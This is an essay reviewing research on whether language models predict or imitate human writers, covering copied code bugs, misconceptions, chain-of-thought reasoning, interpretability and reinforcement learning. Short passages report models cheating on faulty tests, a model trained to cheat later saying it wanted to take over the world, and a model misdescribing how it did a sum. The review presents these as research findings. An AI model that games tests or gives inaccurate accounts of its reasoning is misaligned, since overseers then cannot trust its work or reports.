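Programmers often correct their mistakes later, and public archives keep both versions, so researchers can check whether a model writes the mistake or the correction. The early evidence was about carelessness in general. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) describes OpenAI's Codex, a GPT model with extra training on public code. Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained subtle bugs, even when the prompt told it to write correct code.

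Larger Codex models wrote more correct code after both buggy and clean prompts, but the gap between the two widened. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains this as unwanted imitation. In the training text, bugs are more common after buggy code than after clean code, so a better predictor makes more use of bugs in the prompt when predicting what comes next. Log loss rewards this even though the programmer wants correct code.

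A model that fails to complete buggy code is not always imitating a writer who makes mistakes. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) changed small details in half-written programs so that the usual way of finishing them would no longer work. On one set of problems, four models correctly finished between 41% and 55% of the unchanged programs, but only between 0.5% and 3.1% of the changed ones. They often wrote the same ending for both versions, so these failures came from missing the problem rather than from anticipating a writer's errors.

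Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested whether models write the same bugs as programmers. They took 546 real bugs from open-source Java projects and gave seven models the code before each faulty line. In one example, a programmer called a function on an object named p1 when the code needed p2, and GPT-3.5 wrote p1 too. On average, each model wrote 151 lines that matched or resembled the corrected version and 149 that matched or resembled the bug. Of GPT-4o's 184 buggy lines, 152 were identical to the programmer's.

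The 1:1 ratio makes sense for a predictor that has seen both the buggy and the fixed versions, because the code before the line is the same in both and doesn't show which comes next. But the bugs come from a well-known public collection, so GPT-4o may have memorized them.

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) tried to separate bugs that models memorized from bugs they write out of habit. They checked 16,899 one-line Java bugs and their fixes against the public code that their models had trained on. For 67% of the pairs, they found neither version there, and when they found only one, it was more often the fix. The models still wrote the buggy line far more often than the fixed one. This tendency was much stronger when the bug had been in the training data, and only slightly weaker when the fix had been.

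Memory therefore can't be the whole explanation. Programmers may often write these bugs by following the usual pattern where it's wrong, and a model that relies on the same pattern would go wrong there too. We can't tell whether a model is doing this or anticipating the programmer's mistake from a dataset made up only of places where programmers failed. The evidence from the models' probabilities is also mixed. The fix scored higher when lines were judged by their lowest or highest token probability, but the bug scored higher on some other measures when the training code had contained only the bug.

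*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that read through a project before adding to it, using some of the strongest recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents did 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair asked for the same missing piece of code, and they differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When that code was insecure, the agents' share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower on average. In a second set of 96 tasks, the agents wrote a new web application next to finished ones that they didn't need. When the finished applications were insecure, the share was only 3.4 points lower.

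When the neighbouring applications had security flaws of a kind that couldn't occur in the new one, the agents' code was nearly as secure as before. So the agents were copying a particular pattern, not reacting to general carelessness. A warning to be careful about existing code reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

Like Maia-2 at a low rating, the agents could make mistakes they were able to recognise. When asked to review their own insecure code, they found the flaw in 70% of cases. When asked why they had written it that way, they said in 76% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. Those explanations may be wrong, but the review results don't depend on them.

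### Widely shared misconceptions

Ordinary writing contains mistakes like the tempting capture. Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so the belief is common in text, and lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to repeat it.

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of false beliefs. Human answers were truthful 94% of the time. The largest models were generally the least truthful, because they had learned the popular answers better. The best model was GPT-3 with a prompt designed to make it helpful and truthful, and its answers were truthful 58% of the time. Some of the apparent ignorance therefore depended on the kind of text the model was continuing.

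The test is now weaker evidence about current models. Its questions and answers have been public since 2021, and in 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules that ignored the questions could score about 80% on its multiple-choice version. A high score may therefore reflect patterns in how the answers were written. The 2021 result is still good evidence about base models, which were not trained to prefer the truth over the popular answer.

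### Learning from a weaker model's answers

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI reported training a model on examples labelled by a much smaller model, which got some of them wrong. If the larger model had learned to predict the labels perfectly, it would have copied every mistake, but it usually did better than the smaller model. The researchers called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

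"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (Burns et al., 2023) trained large models on labels from smaller ones and measured how much of the possible improvement the large models achieved. Suppose the small model is right 70% of the time, and the large one would be right 90% of the time if it trained on correct answers. If the large model reaches 80% after training on the small model's flawed labels, it has recovered half of the gap. GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a model about as good as GPT-2, with a term added to the loss that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers.

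Larger student models also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones. A likely reason is that a large model already knows from pretraining how to tell, say, a favourable review from a hostile one, so it mainly learns from the labels which question to answer. To reproduce the mistakes, it would have to learn something more. The large model can therefore predict its teacher poorly because it is more capable, at least until it learns the mistakes from further training on the same labels. The effect would also be weaker if the teacher's mistakes followed a rule that was easy to learn, as the pupil's do.

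### Playing a weaker student

Teachers and test designers would like simulated students who make the same mistakes as real ones, for example to check whether an exam question is too hard before giving it to a class. If an assistant playing a struggling student gets everything right, the question will look easier than it is.

In their summary of this research, Jiao and colleagues report that the quality of the imitation varies between models and between scales of ability, and that simulated novices may still reason like experts. One paper they cite for this is *LLMs are too smart to be average* (Dongliang Guo, Weili Shi and Sheng Li, 2026). They add that a simulated student who makes a novice's mistakes may still not have a novice's knowledge. For example, at its low settings Maia-2 blunders at the right moments but keeps information that a real beginner lacks.

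Matching the number of mistakes a person makes is also easier than matching the mistakes themselves. An assistant told to score 60% can do so by spoiling four answers in ten at random. In a 2023 study of school mathematics questions, Naiming Liu, Shashank Sonkar and colleagues found that language models could easily give the correct answer but had trouble picking the wrong answer that a student with a particular misconception would choose. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, but the study shows that a model can be good at answering questions and still be poor at predicting students' mistakes.

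People who are good at a task can be poor at predicting how others will do on it, too. Mitchell Nathan and Kenneth Koedinger reported in 2000 that many high-school mathematics teachers expected pupils to find equations easier than the same problems told as stories, but beginners in algebra did better on the stories. In a 1999 study by Pamela Hinds, experts were worse than people with intermediate experience at predicting how long novices would take to do a task. Experts seem to forget which steps they once found difficult.

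Being more skilled than a writer is not enough to predict the writer's mistakes well. Stockfish is far stronger than any of the players in the Maia test, but it matched at most 41% of their moves. Maia differed because it had trained on millions of those players' decisions and learned from each one it failed to predict. Base models get the same kind of feedback on everything people write, including their mistakes. An assistant asked to play a pupil has to use whatever it learned from that feedback, after further training that mostly rewarded it for being right.

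### Systematic and random errors

The chess results give a rough idea of how many of people's mistakes are systematic and how many are random, a distinction Kulveit drew in his comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, and tested it on a set in which exactly half the moves were blunders. It was right 67.7% of the time when given only the position, and 71.7% when also given the players' ratings, the time left on the clock and an engine's evaluation of the position. A forecaster who was right 71.7% of the time and always stated that confidence would have an average loss of 0.86 bits, compared with 1 bit for always saying 50%, so most of the uncertainty about when a player would blunder remained.

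Predicting blunders was easier for groups than for individuals. For positions that had come up more than ten times, another network predicted whether more than a tenth of the players had blundered, and it was right 76.9% of the time. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg suggest that grouping the decisions reduces noise, as would happen if the position made a mistake likely and chance decided who made it. But some of this apparent chance could be systematic for a given player, since the personal models found regular patterns in individual blunders.

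The results on shared bugs, popular misconceptions and copied security flaws also concern systematic errors, though not all of them involve anticipating a mistake. Random errors usually disappear when a model always writes the most likely continuation. A model trained on text from a thousand typists would predict typos at about the rate the typists made them, but at a temperature near zero it would make almost none.

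## Whether models predict by copying human reasoning, and what later training changes

Paul Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict people or by writing out the steps a person would take. Measuring log loss can't settle this question. He proposed comparing a model's direct forecasts of news events with the conclusions of a person the model imitates. Researchers have mostly made this comparison with mathematics problems, which are easier to mark.

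### Reasoning in writing

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave language models school mathematics problems, each preceded by eight solved examples. When the examples showed only the answers, Google's largest model, PaLM, solved 18% of the problems. When they also showed the working, PaLM wrote out its own working and solved 57%. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought.

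Wei and colleagues tested whether the gain from writing out steps came only from the extra computation that more tokens allow. They had a model write a row of dots before each answer, about as many as the characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. The dots made hardly any difference, and neither did writing the steps after the answer. So the content of the steps mattered, and these models had learned to write such steps from people's text. This supports Christiano's view that a model gets some of its ability by copying the steps people use.

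*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason why writing helps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it has to use written text to carry out any long enough series of steps in which each depends on the one before. To work out 17 × 24 × 13 × 9, a model can write 408, then 5,304, then 47,736, reading each result back before the next multiplication. If it has to answer at once, it must do all three multiplications in one pass through its layers.

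Written steps also become less reliable on long, mechanical tasks. Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models on tasks that require tracking something as it changes by fixed rules. Unaided accuracy fell below 50% between 19 and 31 steps. On one test, models reasoning in words were right 17% to 42% of the time, while models that could use a software tool were right 76% to 94% of the time. Further training on worked solutions of the ideal length raised accuracy by less than three percentage points. A person doing thirty such steps by hand would probably make mistakes too, and would do better with a computer.

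Models can now do more without writing anything down. Ryan Greenblatt estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately, could solve about half of the mathematics problems that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. Wang, Low and colleagues report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that reasoning without written steps improves as a base model's log loss falls. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover found a strong correlation between a base model's loss and what the finished assistant can do without written reasoning. Models with a lower loss also tend to be larger, so we can't tell from this correlation how much of the gain comes from better prediction and how much from greater capacity.

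Written and unwritten reasoning can partly replace each other. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a smaller model that reasons at length can often match a larger one that reasons briefly. Wang and colleagues found that some changes in architecture also improve unwritten reasoning, and draganover cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its text through the same layers several times. A looped model could take many more serial steps per token than the 200 Yudkowsky estimated for GPT-4.

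Christiano expected a nearly perfect predictor to have little use for human reasoning steps. Real models are moving in that direction but are still far from it. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models as having five or six settings for how much to reason before answering. These settings would be pointless if the extra reasoning didn't improve the answers.

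### Inside a single pass

A model that answers at once might be running the steps a human would take, very quickly, inside the network, or it might be using another method. Researchers have to trace the computation to find out. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They looked for internal signals that correspond to recognisable ideas, then suppressed or added signals to see how the output changed.

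One of their prompts asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the end of the first line, before Claude began the second, signals for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the signal for "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that ended with "habit". When they added a signal for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending with "green", which didn't rhyme.

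Many poets also choose a rhyme first and write towards it. A model can't copy this habit from finished poems, but guessing the rhyme early would lower its log loss. If a line is likely to end in "rabbit", "starving" is more likely a few words earlier, so a model that has already guessed "rabbit" has a lower loss on "starving".

This weakens Yudkowsky's rap battle argument a little, because a model can plan toward a line's ending in one pass. But planning a single line is much less than an hour of drafting. The example also counts slightly against his expectation that a predictor wouldn't think like a person, since the network learned something like a poet's method.

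Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Only 95 fits both. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught at school, adding the units and carrying the one.

The researchers suggested that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do sums in its head without being shown how. If so, the network copies human reasoning when it explains a sum, but matches only the answer when it does one in its head. Its explanation is a good prediction of what a person would write but a poor description of how it got the answer. So a chain of thought that reads like a person's isn't enough to show that a model reached its answer the same way.

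*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of line breaks, gives a clear example of a model using a method unlike a person's. Some text, such as old email, has a maximum line width. To predict where a line will break, the model has to estimate that width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and determine whether the next word will fit. If the maximum is 60 characters and the line already has 54, "cat" will fit but "elephant" won't. The model receives text as tokens rather than letters, so it also has to learn how many characters each token contains.

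In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander explains why the model represents the character count as spirals in six dimensions. Using a separate internal signal for every possible count would take 100 dimensions for a line of 100 characters, which is inefficient. A single signal that grew with the count would take only one, but the network couldn't reliably tell 54 from 55 or easily compare the count with the line width. Curling the count through six dimensions is a compromise that keeps neighbouring values distinguishable and makes the comparison easier.

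In most such text, a program inserted the breaks by comparing two numbers it already had, so there was no human reasoning to copy. The network had to reconstruct the count from indirect evidence, and it found a method that suited its own components. This is a small version of what Yudkowsky expected, and it resembles how the one-layer transformers estimated belief states by adding up corrections. It doesn't show that models use strange methods when the text contains human ones.

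Lindsey and colleagues said these tracing methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also gone through post-training, so its methods may not all come from learning to predict text.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Today's assistants no longer learn only by predicting what people wrote. Raschka dates the popularity of reasoning models to OpenAI's o1, followed about four months later by DeepSeek-R1, whose developers published their method. These models also learn through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a chain of thought before its answer and a program checks the answer. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes this training as letting pretrained models "form their own chains of thought".

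*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the usual recipe as training a base model to imitate long worked solutions, then using reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also made a model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on worked solutions. During training, its accuracy on a 2024 American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. It learned to stop and recheck its work, as people do, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages.

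People disagree about what later training adds. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes treats it mainly as favouring some of the patterns a model learned from text over others. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic, applies a similar idea to an assistant's character. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

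Their account explains why, when Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on programming tasks, the model also became worse in unrelated ways, including saying that it wanted to take over the world. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to its character being an honest programmer, who cheats on 1% of tasks, and 10% to an unscrupulous one, who cheats on half. One example of cheating raises the probability of the unscrupulous character to 85%, and that character would do other bad things too. If the instructions ask for the cheating, both characters would do it, so the example is no evidence for either. In Anthropic's experiments, asking for the cheating stopped the bad behaviour from spreading.

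On this account, post-training changes the probabilities of who the Assistant is, as an ideal predictor does for an unknown author. Marks and colleagues weren't sure that the account is complete or that it will still hold as developers do more post-training. It also concerns character more than skill, since taking on the character of an honest programmer doesn't teach a model to prove a theorem.

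Some direct tests of skill support the idea of selection. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each many attempts at the same problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts increased, the base models caught up and then solved more of the problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. The trained model does far better with one attempt at each problem, but with 500 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both.

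Constantin Venhoff and colleagues (2025) steered a base model's activations towards particular kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result, at the moments when a reasoning model would take them. Without changing the base model's parameters, this closed up to 91% of the performance gap between the two models while steering it on only 12% of tokens. The base model could evidently already take most of these steps but did not use them at the right moments.

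Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found that habits learned from text can determine how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. They trained two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%. Qwen already tended to check its work and backtrack after a bad start. When the researchers first showed Llama examples of those habits, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers. The models gained here by copying human ways of working, and the form of the reasoning mattered more than its correctness.

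Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can add something. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer than usual. On some logic puzzles, it went from failing nearly every attempt to usually succeeding. The generalisation studies listed in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* also conflict. One found that reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other subjects better than further training on examples did. Another found that the benefits were uneven and that rarer tasks needed extra training data.

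The distinction between selecting and adding is less useful for long tasks. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps, and a base model has a 50% chance of writing a good step each time. It would complete the proof about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training raises the chance to 97% per step, the model succeeds about 22% of the time. The base model might already have written any of these steps, so in one sense the training only selected. But in practice nobody could have got the proof from the base model by trying repeatedly. By the measure in Byrnes's example, this training contributes about 48 bits, compared with the 8 bits he guesses for all of post-training. An untrained network could also produce the proof by luck, and nobody would conclude that pretraining adds nothing.

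Training for success also rewards methods that people wouldn't use or approve of. Byrnes notes that early reinforcement learning on checkable answers sometimes used faulty tests that models could pass by cheating, and that heavy users reported more lying and cheating from reasoning models than from earlier ones. People cheat too, so those reports don't show where the behaviour came from. But a predictor would cheat only as often as the writers it predicts, whereas a model rewarded for passing a faulty test will cheat whenever that works.

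### Problems that no person had solved

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. She describes them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* One solution is a new algorithm for linear programming, which means finding the best plan under limits that can be written as simple sums, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries. Efficient methods already existed, but in all of them the number of arithmetic steps could grow with the number of digits in the data. The new algorithm's step count depends only on how many quantities and limits there are. The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges always joins any two corners of a high-dimensional solid.

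Nobody had written down these solutions, so no model could have found them in its training text. They refute the human-ceiling argument for the systems that developers build, but not for a model trained only to predict human text, because OpenAI's models also get reinforcement learning and can reason at great length. They also don't confirm Yudkowsky's view that log loss pushes a model past human ability.

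OpenAI's models give some idea of how much later training can do without better prediction. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses the company's published figures to point out that GPT-5.2's base model had a loss close to GPT-4's, though GPT-4 came out almost three years earlier. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

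Prediction has also been improving faster since early 2026. Cotra and colleagues calculate that average log loss, in natural logarithms, fell by about 0.022 a year until then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. This means the typical probability a model gave to the actual next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. The mathematical results came during this faster period, when both pretraining and later methods were improving, so their timing doesn't show which was responsible. The loss figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

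Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to separate the two contributions statistically. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their scores on an index of general ability to a simple formula:

score = a + b × (base model's average log loss) + c × (release date)

Ivanov estimates that the constant c, the gain per year for models whose base models predict equally well, is 6.9 points. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress with prediction held constant was about 52% as fast (range 35% to 75%). The result hardly changed when he measured the loss on web pages or other text instead of code, which addresses part of the objection to OpenAI's figures.

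The 52% is a share of the recent rate of progress, not of a model's total ability. Ivanov isn't sure that it applies to the strongest closed models. Some of the gains attributed to later training may also come from pretraining, because log loss counts every token alike. Two base models could have the same loss while one is better at mathematics and the other at celebrity gossip. If developers have been adding more mathematics to the pretraining text, the resulting improvement would show up in c.

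In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), Raschka writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it use that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to tasks. This account fits the selection experiments better than it fits a new algorithm, which wasn't available until a system worked it out.

Long reasoning is one way a system can get from knowledge to something new. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that stop improving once they reason for longer than they did in training from models that keep improving. He thinks o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were the first kind, and that developers learned to make the second kind only within the past year. He expects the improvement to continue longest in subjects such as mathematics, where partial progress is easy to recognise.

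Byrnes thought, roughly, that his sealed box of language models couldn't recognise progress without something like reinforcement learning. The 2026 results are compatible with his view, since the systems had such training. But they make his limit of a small step past human work harder to defend, because specialists had tried and failed for decades to take this step.

### What the two names describe

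"Predictor" describes what pretraining rewards, and "imitator" describes where much of a model's behaviour came from. The evidence doesn't support treating them as different mechanisms. A network that fits both descriptions can choose a rhyme much as a poet does, add two numbers by a method no school teaches, and locate a line break by rotating spiral-shaped internal representations. Finding out which method it uses for a given task requires examining how it does that task.

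The word "predictor" also becomes less accurate after post-training. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on a set of exam questions (answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time) and that post-training made its calibration much worse. The finished assistant still computes a probability for every token, but these probabilities now determine what the assistant itself is likely to write, rather than estimating what some writer would put next.

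In *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit argued that language models fit a theory of the brain as a predictor, except that they then lacked a tight loop between acting on the world and seeing the effects. He listed reasons why the loop might close, and in some systems it partly has. When an agent writes a program, runs it and reads the error message, its next prediction depends on something it did.
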